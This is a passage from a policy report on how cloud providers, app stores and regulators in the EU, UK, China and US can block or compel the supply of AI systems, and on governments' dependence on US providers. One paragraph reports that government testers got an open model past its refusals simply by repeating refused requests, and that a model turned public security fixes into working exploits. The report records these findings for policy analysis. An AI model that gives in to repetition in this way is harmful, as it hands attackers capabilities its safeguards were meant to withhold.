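The EU's Data Act makes it easier for customers to change clouds. Since September 2025, cloud contracts have had to let a customer start switching with no more than two months' notice and normally finish within 30 days. If 30 days is technically unworkable, the old provider can extend the move to seven months. It must keep the service running during the move. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching, including data transfer. *EU Digital Package at a glance* (2025), a summary of the Commission's November 2025 reform proposals, forecasts some relaxation of these rules.

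This duty to continue supply begins when the customer decides to leave, so it does little for a developer that a cloud company suspends overnight for breaking its terms. The Data Act would be more useful to a developer that expects trouble and starts switching providers before it is suspended.

Banks and insurers have more protection. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires their contracts for important digital services to include a transition period, so that the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves elsewhere. In November 2025 European financial regulators named 19 suppliers as critical, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The regulators can inspect these companies and recommend changes. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend or end their use of a supplier.

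No AI model developer was on that list. A regulator could use DORA to stop German banks from running anything, including AI systems, on a badly managed cloud. But the regulator would be judging whether the cloud can withstand outages and attacks, so a biased credit-scoring model on a reliable cloud would pass.

### Britain's court orders and its competition decision

Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom the clearest British power over infrastructure. The Act covers services on which users share content, search engines and pornography sites. If such a service persistently breaks its duties, or the risk of harm is serious enough, Ofcom can ask a court for either of two kinds of order:

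- A service restriction order binds companies that help to provide the service. The Act's examples include payment firms and advertising services, but the definition covers anyone who facilitates the service "directly or indirectly", which seems to include a cloud host.
- An access restriction order binds companies that can impede British users' access to the service, such as internet providers and app stores.

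Ofcom can't issue these orders itself, and the court must find them necessary and proportionate. This takes longer, but the intermediary gets a clear instruction and doesn't have to judge whether the service is legal, whereas Apple and Google had to make that judgment when they received Kamp's notice.

Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot. In February 2026 Ofcom said it could not investigate the making of illegal images on Grok's standalone service, unlike Grok on X, because of how the law applies to chatbots. A chatbot that only talks to one user, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography could be outside the Act. Ofcom would then have no basis to ask a court for an order against it, however harmful its answers. Also in February 2026, the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

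Britain has its own version of DORA. Since January 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then set resilience standards for a designated supplier and, if it breaks the rules, restrict the services it provides to financial firms. A year after the scheme began, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

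Britain's competition authority has been gentler with the big cloud providers than the European Commission has. An independent panel at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the authority prioritise investigations that could lead to "strategic market status", which allows binding rules on a company's conduct. On 31 March 2026 the CMA chose instead to work with both companies on voluntary changes and to investigate only Microsoft's business software, such as Windows, Word and Copilot.

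Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority published commitments by Amazon Web Services and Microsoft* reports that the two companies have offered customers who move a service to a rival at least 180 days without data transfer fees. Both will also charge less for moving data between clouds, connect their data centres directly to each other's and Google's, and extend to British customers any interoperability standards that the EU adopts under the Data Act.

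These steps are non-binding, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* points out. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the decision prompted debate about whether the CMA was doing enough in a sector that increasingly supports AI. The CMA's October review was lukewarm, telling AWS and Microsoft to do more and keeping open the possibility of a full investigation (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026).

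On the same day, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft's business software strategic market status. It must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). The status could affect which AI assistants work well inside Word and Excel, and how much Microsoft charges customers who run its software on other clouds. It would not require Azure to host any particular model.

### China's app stores

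China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text, images, audio or video. Article 13 requires app stores to verify that such an app has completed its security assessment and filing before they list it. If the app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, warn its operator, suspend it or remove it.

This rule is easier for a store to follow than Article 24 of the AI Act. China already reviews public chatbots before launch, so the store only has to check whether the state has accepted the service. A European distributor usually has to rely on the maker's own declaration.

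Since September 2025, a second rule has required app stores to ask every developer whether its app offers AI-generated content. If it does, the store must check the developer's material on how it labels that content.

Foreign companies that run app stores in China must enforce these rules too. In August 2023, two weeks before the main rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed official permits. Some of the apps were simple front ends for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI did not offer in China.

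Cloud providers seem to have no equivalent duty to check a customer's AI filing before renting it servers, but their more general duties lead to a similar result. Hosting companies may not put a website online from a server in mainland China unless it is registered with the authorities. Network operators must verify customers' identities for many services and stop transmitting banned information when they find it. The registration check concerns the website and its owner, so a host could accept a registered site whose chatbot has not been through the security assessment.

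China's 2023 rules on generative AI treat a cloud company that offers ready-made models to the public through an API as a provider, so it must complete the filing itself if the service can shape public opinion. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 has the internet regulator tell "relevant institutions" to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking the service.

The table covers the main instruments and asks whether each can make a company block an AI system or keep carrying one.

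| Instrument | Whom it binds | Can it block an AI system? | Can it compel supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 24 | Distributors of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the distributor has reason to think the system breaks the rules | No |
| EU market surveillance law, Article 14 | The system's operator, then hosts and internet providers | Yes, for serious risks and as a last resort | No |
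| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts, hubs and app stores | Yes, if the content is illegal, after a notice or order | No, but hosts must explain removals |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Designated gatekeepers; decision on AWS and Azure pending | No | Fair access to app stores; no such rule for clouds yet |
| EU and national competition law | Dominant companies | No | Yes, case by case |
| EU Data Act | Cloud providers | No | Only while a customer is switching |
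| EU DORA | Financial firms and 19 critical suppliers | Only by making financial firms stop using a supplier | Transition period in contracts for important services |
| UK Online Safety Act | Companies named in a court order | Yes, if the Act covers the service | No |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Only by restricting a supplier's services to financial firms | No |
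| UK cloud commitments | Amazon and Microsoft, voluntarily | No | No |
| China's deep synthesis and labelling rules | App stores | Yes, before listing or afterwards | No |
| China's website registration rules | Hosting companies | Yes, if the website is unregistered | No |

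## Can developers and users avoid the large providers?

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model and a powerful enough server can run the model without a cloud company's permission. One server is enough for some of the best open models. But serving millions of people takes hundreds or thousands of chips, and few companies other than the large providers have that many to spare.

### A trillion parameters on one server

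Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported on 29 October that the French AI developer Mistral had published the weights of its flagship model on Hugging Face. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). It uses only about 52 billion of them for each token it writes, which keeps the calculation fairly light. But the parameters it uses change from token to token, so the machine has to hold all of them in memory.

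The memory needed depends on how many bits store each parameter. At 8 bits (one byte), 1.05 trillion parameters fill 1.05 terabytes. At 4 bits they should fill 525 gigabytes, but the actual file takes about 610, mainly because Nvidia's 4-bit format adds scaling numbers to preserve accuracy. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral asks for four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips to run the 4-bit version. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) recommends an eight-chip server with more than a terabyte of memory.

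| Hardware | Memory | Version that fits | TPP | Share of the US limit of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 640 GB | 4-bit, barely | 127,000 | 1.1% |
| 4 B200s (half a server) | About 720 GB | 4-bit | 144,000 | 1.2% |
| 16 H100s (two servers) | 1,280 GB | 8-bit | 253,000 | 2.1% |
| 8 B200s (one server) | About 1,440 GB | 8-bit | 288,000 | 2.4% |

All four setups have far less compute than the amount at which a foreign data centre needs a US licence to serve a Chinese company. The eight H100s have only 30 gigabytes of memory left after loading the model, and every active conversation uses some of it. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model of similar size, takes about 520 gigabytes at 4 bits, according to the how-to site Local AI Master, so it would leave about four times as much memory free.

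Few people have published speeds for Mistral Large 4, so the number of users a server could support is an estimate. DeepSeek's figures for one day's service in February 2025 imply about 8,600 output tokens a second for each eight-chip server. A lone server running Mistral Large 4 would be much slower, because DeepSeek's model was smaller and the company spread it over many servers to keep every chip busy. At 1,000 tokens a second, the lone server could answer about 50 people at once at 20 tokens a second each. That might be enough for a company with a thousand or more staff, since most of them would not be waiting for an answer at the same moment.

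A much cheaper machine is enough for the tenants' helpline. Spider's Web reports that Hugging Face's team ran the model on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. The 4-bit version doesn't fit on that computer, so they must have compressed the model further, and Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much this reduces quality. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 33 seconds, and the computer could write 2,600 of them a day running nonstop. That could serve a few hundred tenants, although some would have to wait.

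Running a model independently usually costs more than using a hosted service. Thunder Compute, a small host, advertises machines that can run Kimi K2.6 from $1.09 an hour, apparently the price of one older chip. Eight chips at that price cost about $6,400 a month. The same money buys roughly 3 billion output tokens from Mistral's own service at $2.10 per million. To match that, a server would have to generate about 1,200 tokens a second around the clock. Counting the hosted service's charges for input might halve the required rate, but few organisations keep a server that busy.

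Some users would pay extra to avoid a supplier's rules. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the US government can run them on isolated classified networks with no usage policy to negotiate, which would avoid the kind of dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic. But the government would have to accept a weaker model. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released two days later, scores 150.

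### Small hosts and foreign clouds

A user who can't buy a server can rent one from a small host, and can usually find another host if the first refuses. But the host may need permission from the model's developer. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone may use that model commercially, but a company offering it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. The gpt-oss models and Mistral's previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, use the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't have this condition.

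The largest open models are also too big for many small hosts. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes even at 4 bits. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing capacity, says eight chips with 192 gigabytes each could hold little more than the weights, so a host needs several linked servers. According to Northflank, another vendor, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a production service. Sixty-four B200 chips total about 2.3 million TPP, or 19 per cent of the US limit, compared with 1 per cent for a server running Kimi K2.6.

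Hosts and owners of Nvidia hardware still depend on Nvidia's software. Many hosts run models with vLLM, a free program whose setup guide, *Kimi K3*, requires a recent Nvidia driver and the newest version of CUDA. Nvidia can't easily switch off chips it has already sold, but it could make new models harder to run on them by withholding updates.

Foreign clouds can serve customers whom American companies refuse. Moonshot sells Kimi K3 through its own service at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Mistral sells access to chips and hosted models from Europe. Customers of these clouds depend on a foreign company's terms and government, and some can't send confidential data to China. A foreign cloud that uses American chips must obey US export rules, so it can't offer a Chinese company unlimited computing power.

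People in embargoed countries have the most reason to avoid accounts. According to *Mistral Large 3*, a page on the Iranian site rgb.ir, the model's published weights run on a person's own hardware "with no account and no country list". Iranian users still need that hardware, and US law bars exports of advanced AI chips to Iran.

### Training without a rented cloud

A developer can also avoid the large clouds by building its own data centre. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). A rack of 72 such chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so all 3,800 would need around 6 megawatts before cooling. Some training sites use hundreds of megawatts. Mistral plans to have a gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

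This route is open only to companies that can raise a lot of money. Mistral raised 3 billion euros in September 2026, according to news.at. It bought its own chips, so it did not depend on a cloud company for training, but it still needed Nvidia to supply them. When Mistral released the model's weights, Microsoft was the first large cloud provider to offer the model, which suggests that a developer with its own data centres still wants to reach the large cloud providers' customers.

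Another option is to spread training over many small sites, so that no single provider hosts enough of it to notice or stop it. The difficulty is that in ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step. For a trillion-parameter model, each exchange could involve about a terabyte, which takes more than two hours over a one-gigabit internet connection. Over a run of 10,000 steps, transfers alone would take two and a half years.

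Researchers reduce the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then averaging the changes. If the sites in this example exchanged results every 100 steps, the transfers would take about nine days. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the model worse. Every site also needs enough memory for a full copy, unless the sites divide up the model as well.

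In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines in several countries. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations, by a standard rule of thumb (6 × parameters × training tokens). Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model of January 2026, took about 100 times as many. Since INTELLECT-1, groups have trained larger models on scattered machines, but none is publicly known to be a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that the method will become more useful, because each year developers can reach a given level of performance with less hardware, which can also be cheaper and more widely spread.

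Most people who want a model for a particular purpose can fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on new examples. This typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that would be under 5.8 × 10²² operations, which 700 H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed could do in about two and a half days. A Chinese company could rent that many H100s from a Norwegian data centre without a US licence.

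### How far open models trail closed ones

If every large cloud refused to host a closed model, its users would have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag equaled 8 points on the Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on a separate index of hacking ability.

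The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got a similar result. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in AISI's tests.

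These numbers don't establish a trend, because AISI's gap shrank while Epoch's general gap grew slightly, and they used different tests and models. Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The American testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

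On hacking tasks, open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which roughly limits the delay that clouds can cause by refusing to host a closed model. If all the clouds dropped a model on its release day, users would wait about that long for an open equivalent. If they dropped it three months after release, the wait would be one to four months. Users would also need time to find hardware. The estimate assumes that developers keep publishing weights, but Alibaba already sells some of its strongest models only through an API.

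A closed model can also be better than an open one in ways that general scores don't show. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. If they are right, a business that lost access to Claude could switch to a worse model immediately instead of waiting for one as good as Claude.

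### Why nobody can recall a published model

A hub can delete a model's files from its own servers but not from other people's machines. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes about 80 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. Anyone who has downloaded it can run it offline, give it to others or upload it to another hub, as Civitai's users did.

Deleting a model still has some effect. People without technical skills may not find another copy, and existing copies become outdated without the developer's improvements, though they keep any dangerous abilities they had.

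It is easier to remove an open model's safeguards than to take the model out of circulation. Mistral says Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests in its tests, the best result among the open models it compared. But refusals come from training, and AISI says that someone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers got past the refusals of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, without retraining it, by repeating refused requests a few times until the model complied.

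The harm can start soon after release. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates. At that reported cost, an attacker would need little compute. A cloud company that noticed could close the account, but the attacker could move the same model file to another host.

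Washington's voluntary review of frontier models has not covered open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if it did, officials would have to act before the developer published the weights, because a letter like the one that took Fable 5 off the market would be too late after that.

### Is control through compute becoming obsolete?

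Some researchers conclude that governments and cloud companies are losing the ability to control AI through compute. Ansari summarises an argument by the researcher Alexander that efficient open-weight models make such control partly obsolete, because deployment no longer has to pass through a small number of clouds. Developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, and they publish the models as files that anyone can copy and run on a few chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A rule that applies only to large clouds would therefore miss a growing share of use.

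*The Open-Weight Paradox* compares model weights to encryption software, which governments could not keep from spreading, rather than to uranium centrifuges. It argues that restricting open models on its own moves the danger to places that are harder to monitor. It proposes governing hardware instead, for example with chips that can prove what they are running, starting with voluntary use on new chips. That might work in the long run, but it would not affect the millions of AI chips already installed.

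The main objection to the obsolescence argument is that a mass service needs far more hardware than one person does. DeepSeek's public chatbot ran on about 227 servers on an average day in early 2025 and generated 168 billion tokens. Generating that many tokens on lone servers would have taken about 1,900 of them at 1,000 tokens a second each, the guess used earlier for Mistral Large 4. A large operator therefore gets much more output from each chip and can charge less than most small ones. Newer open models also need more memory, and agents that work for hours use far more tokens than a chatbot.

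Those who think developers and users can avoid the large providers and those who think they can't are both partly right, because they have different uses of AI in mind. Providers have the most control over popular services, such as a chatbot with 50 million users, because these need large and visible amounts of compute. They have the least control over a skilled attacker or a small firm that needs only one server. Controlling compute is therefore a reasonable way to influence the AI market but a poor way to prevent rare, serious misuse of models whose weights are already public.

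### What providers can stop, delay or not reach

The delays in the table are estimates based on the evidence above. They apply to cases where providers act on their own, without a government ordering every company to refuse.

| Deployment | What providers can do | Likely delay for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Product built on a closed model whose developer refuses | Stop it until the user switches models | Days to switch to a weaker model; up to 4 to 7 months for an equal one |
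| Closed model that one cloud drops | Block that route | Hours to months, depending on the customer's contracts and approvals |
| Open-weight chatbot with millions of users | Stop it only if nearly all large hosts refuse | A year or more to build enough capacity |
| Start-up's product on an open-weight model | Delay it | Days or weeks to move to another host |
| New frontier model from a developer without its own chips | Stop training only if nearly all large hosts refuse | Probably years, because the developer needs money, power and chips |
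| Downloaded model on the user's own server | Nothing, except withhold updates and new chips | None |

A start-up that expects trouble with its provider can cheaply shorten the delay in switching by keeping a copy of its model and testing it on a second host in advance. Preparing a backup is much more expensive for a popular chatbot, because reserving a second set of several hundred servers would nearly double its largest cost.

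## What does dependence on US providers mean for other governments?

When a country's courts, hospitals and companies rent AI and cloud services from American firms, the US government gains some say over whether those services run. It used that power against foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026, and it is now using it against the International Criminal Court (ICC), the tribunal in The Hague that tries individuals for war crimes and genocide. Providers have also cut off foreign customers when no American law seems to have required it.

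### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order for sanctions on ICC officials, and the Treasury put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. American companies could no longer provide him with services without a licence. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info, puts the maximum criminal penalties for violations at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

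In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled the email address of Karim Khan, the ICC prosecutor under US sanctions, and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025). Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended services to the ICC, but it did not say who had disconnected him.

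Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, gave British MPs a clearer answer in February 2026. He said the decision was the ICC's, according to the transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). When an MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanction and so Khan was cut off, Milward answered "We did", then added that the court can switch its own users on and off.

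Both accounts may be partly true. Most likely Microsoft told the court that it could not lawfully serve Khan, and the court switched off his account to protect everyone else's. In that case the cause was a binding American order, which Microsoft applied narrowly. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), the British government pointed to Microsoft's strong denial of the report when asked in Parliament how it would stop foreign firms from suddenly withdrawing software from public bodies.

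### Sanctions on the whole court

The US went much further on 9 October 2026, when it sanctioned the ICC itself. *Piece by piece* (Quell, 2026) reports that American firms, including technology companies, have six months to end their ties with the court. *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* (National Law Review) explains that the Treasury also issued four general licences, which let certain dealings continue. One covers IT and cloud services, and the broadest expires on 7 April 2027.

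The International Criminal Court (ICC) would have a lot to replace if it stopped using US providers. According to Justice Info, its prosecutors review evidence with software from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year contract signed in 2022, and store it in a system from a Boston company. Microsoft helped to build the infrastructure. The court has begun to prepare for a break. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was moving from Microsoft Office to openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

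Moving to European suppliers may not be enough. The ICC has also had to end its relationship with Axa, according to The Week's *America’s war on the ICC*. Axa is a French insurer, but it does business in the United States and could face penalties there. A European cloud company with American customers or investors would face the same risk.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, which is 49.13 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs a large oil refinery in India. In July 2025 the EU included Nayara in new sanctions over the war in Ukraine, and Microsoft suspended services to the company. Staff lost access to Outlook and Teams, and Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

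Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, saying it couldn't access its own data despite holding fully paid licences. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) quotes Nayara's claim that Microsoft had relied solely on its own "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions. Those sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU, including Microsoft's European subsidiaries, and to business done there. They don't normally apply to an American company that supplies an Indian one.

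Microsoft restored the services two days after the High Court issued notice to it and before the hearing, WorldECR (2025) reported. The company said it was in discussions with the EU. The EU had not lifted the sanctions, so Microsoft could probably have kept Nayara connected all along. It had been cautious because only keeping the services running seemed to carry legal risk, until Nayara's lawsuit made cutting them off risky too.

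India's government had not asked for the suspension, and as far as anyone knows, Washington had not either. A provider that operates in many countries may apply the strictest rule it faces in any of them to customers in the others. But courts in the customer's country can push back when the provider has a large business there, as Microsoft does in India.

### Fable 5 outside the United States

Anthropic could legally have kept Fable 5 open to Americans in June 2026, but out of caution it shut the model down for them too. A hospital in Leeds or a bank in Milan would have lost access under the US government's order alone.

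European politicians were alarmed. British MP Al Carns said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or testing the model, according to mitk.am's *Զարթոնքի կոչ* (2026), an Armenian round-up of reactions. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

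The practical damage was small. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) claims that losing access severely disrupted European science because many institutions had built the models into their research. That is hard to believe of Fable 5, because it had been on sale for three days and customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

The same order could do much more harm if it applied to a model that businesses had used for a year. It would also be easier to keep in force if the developer knew its users' nationalities and could cut off only foreigners. In June, American companies lost access to Fable 5 too, and had good reason to complain to their own government. Fewer American voters would have objected if only foreigners had lost access. American organisations regained access first, while foreign customers waited until July.

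### Three kinds of dependence

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute distinguish three things that politicians often conflate: where a data centre is, which country's company runs it, and which country's company supplied its chips. Each can give a different government some control. If a Dutch ministry uses Microsoft's Azure servers in the Netherlands, Dutch authorities can inspect the building or order it to close. The US government can give orders to Microsoft, and can use export rules to control the sale of Nvidia's chips and, in some cases, what a data centre does with them afterwards.

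The United States hosts far more AI compute than any other country. Epoch AI's 2025 database of AI supercomputers put about 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though it covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. The Oxford group found that only 32 countries have sites where customers can rent AI chips. Its count does not account for the size of each site, so it shows which countries have AI compute but not how much.

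American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres in the Oxford data, so a country can host a lot of compute but have little control over it.

Chips are the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. Outside China, nearly every large AI system runs on chips designed by American companies, mostly Nvidia, and made in Taiwan.

### Europe's laws and sovereignty criteria

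The EU's main legislative response is a planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in April 2025. It aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to set common rules for public bodies that buy cloud services.

The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 sets criteria for the Commission's own cloud purchases. It rates suppliers from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, day-to-day operations and supply chain. Level 4 means full EU control with no critical dependence on anyone outside. A data centre full of Nvidia chips is unlikely to reach that level on supply chain, so a buyer who wants modern AI has to accept less. The Commission wrote the framework for a purchase of up to 180 million euros of cloud services over six years. By comparison, Microsoft's latest investment in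 Britain alone is about £23 billion, according to Milward.

France's SecNumCloud label is stricter about ownership. A single non-European shareholder may hold at most 24 per cent of a certified provider, and all non-European shareholders together may hold at most 39 per cent. In December 2025 S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence firm Thales, obtained the label for a service built on Google's cloud technology. The US government can't give orders to S3NS as it can to Google. But S3NS still needs Google's software updates, and the label gives it no right to Google's or Anthropic's best models.

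### National computing projects

Publicly funded computers are much smaller than those the leading AI developers use. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich that Germany and the EU paid for, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which provide roughly 2 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. JUPITER also has to serve climate scientists, physicists and many others. India's government offers start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 chips at subsidised prices. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Britain's AI minister pointed to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

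The EU's largest plan is for up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, for which the Commission wants to raise 20 billion euros. None is running yet. Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026), in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*, cite forecasts that imply about $700 billion of capital spending by large technology companies in 2026. The EU's fund would equal about 3 per cent of that.

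Owning the machines doesn't exempt governments from American export rules. The chips in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 380 million, about 32 times the limit in the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule. The German public laboratory in Jülich that runs JUPITER would need a US licence to let a Chinese company use 1,000 of those chips.

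The rule makes it harder for Brazil and the four Asian countries that it singles out to equip their own AI centres than to depend on US providers. The Brazilian government would need US government approval to equip its own centre, while Amazon could equip one in São Paulo without that approval.

Europeans could face similar limits. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, since abandoned, put only ten of the EU's 27 members in its top tier. The other 17, including Poland and Portugal, would have had quotas.

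### Promises and spare suppliers

American cloud companies have tried to reassure foreign governments by contract. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Milward told MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end". He also mentioned Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run disconnected for a time, though only for some kinds of work. Amazon opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, staffed by EU residents.

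A provider's promise to challenge a US order in court would help if the order took effect slowly, as with the six-month deadline for the ICC. It would have done little in June, when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within five hours. A contract cannot oblige an American company to break American law while it waits for a court to rule.

Large European firms are also speeding up efforts to spread their risk among several AI suppliers, according to Shafaqna, which summarises a Reuters report but gives no numbers. Using several suppliers protects a firm well against an order to a single developer. The June shutdown would hardly have affected a French bank that used Claude, an OpenAI model and Mistral. But if all the bank's suppliers were American, a rule covering every American model would cut off all of them at once.

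The table estimates whether each response would keep a European organisation's AI service running.

| Response | US order about one model | US sanctions on the organisation | US export rules on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud's data centre in Europe | No | No | No |
| American cloud technology run by a European company | Only for models not covered by the order | Probably for a while, without updates | No |
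| European host with American chips and an open-weight model | Yes | Yes, if the host will risk its American business | Installed chips keep working; new ones may need approval |
| Several suppliers, one of them European | Yes | Only through the European supplier | No |
| Provider's promise to go to court | Probably too slow | Perhaps a delay | No |

The third response, running an open-weight model on a European host, protects best against a sudden cut-off. But the model would be some months behind the best American ones, and users would rely on developers continuing to publish weights. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told the Science Media Center, a press office for scientists, that nobody should count on developers doing so, according to The Decoder.

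### The case for depending on American providers

Milward argued to MPs that new technologies usually benefit the economies that adopt them fastest more than the countries that invent them. He thinks Britain should concentrate on using AI rather than copying expensive infrastructure and models. Microsoft would gain if Britain agreed, but independent researchers make a similar point about Europe. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models like Fable 5. He proposes securing access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Europe has leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

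Security is a stronger argument for a small state. Brackett argues that cloud policy shouldn't begin with rules about location, because they do little to keep attackers out. She cites a Google report in which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from 32 days to five. A ministry with a handful of engineers will struggle to fix its own servers that fast, while a hyperscaler has thousands of people to do it.

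Ukraine's experience shows that foreign infrastructure can protect a government from an enemy while leaving it exposed to a change of policy by an ally. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament allowed government data to leave the country, and Amazon and Microsoft helped to copy the data to servers abroad. Soon afterwards, a Russian missile hit a government data centre. Three years later, when the US was pressuring Ukraine, the American company Maxar briefly cut off the country's access to satellite images on the US government's instructions.

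Milward answers that the United States has no economic interest in cutting off its allies. That is probably right about whole countries, but it is less reassuring about single institutions, as the ICC has found, or single models.

Governments can depend on US providers for some services and not others. Europe's main weather forecasting centre owns its supercomputers and runs its AI on them, according to Larosa and colleagues, while the private companies that turn forecasts into advice for farmers and insurers mostly rent American clouds. If the US government cut off access to those clouds, the storm warnings would still go out. Larosa and colleagues would keep that division, with public infrastructure for core data and early warnings and a competitive market for the rest.

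To copy this arrangement, a government needs to know which of its services could not keep running without a foreign provider. Britain may not know this. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether the government intended to start measuring how much public service infrastructure depends on foreign clouds.

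## Should providers decide, and what would hold them to account?

A government that depends on a foreign cloud can at least complain to another government, but an American company whose host drops it usually has only its contract to rely on. Compute providers can stop an AI system quickly and can record who rented what, but they often can't tell whether a system is dangerous, and US law rarely makes them explain a refusal. It would make sense to let providers suspend a customer for a few days in an emergency and have a judge decide on anything longer.

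### What providers can do that regulators can't

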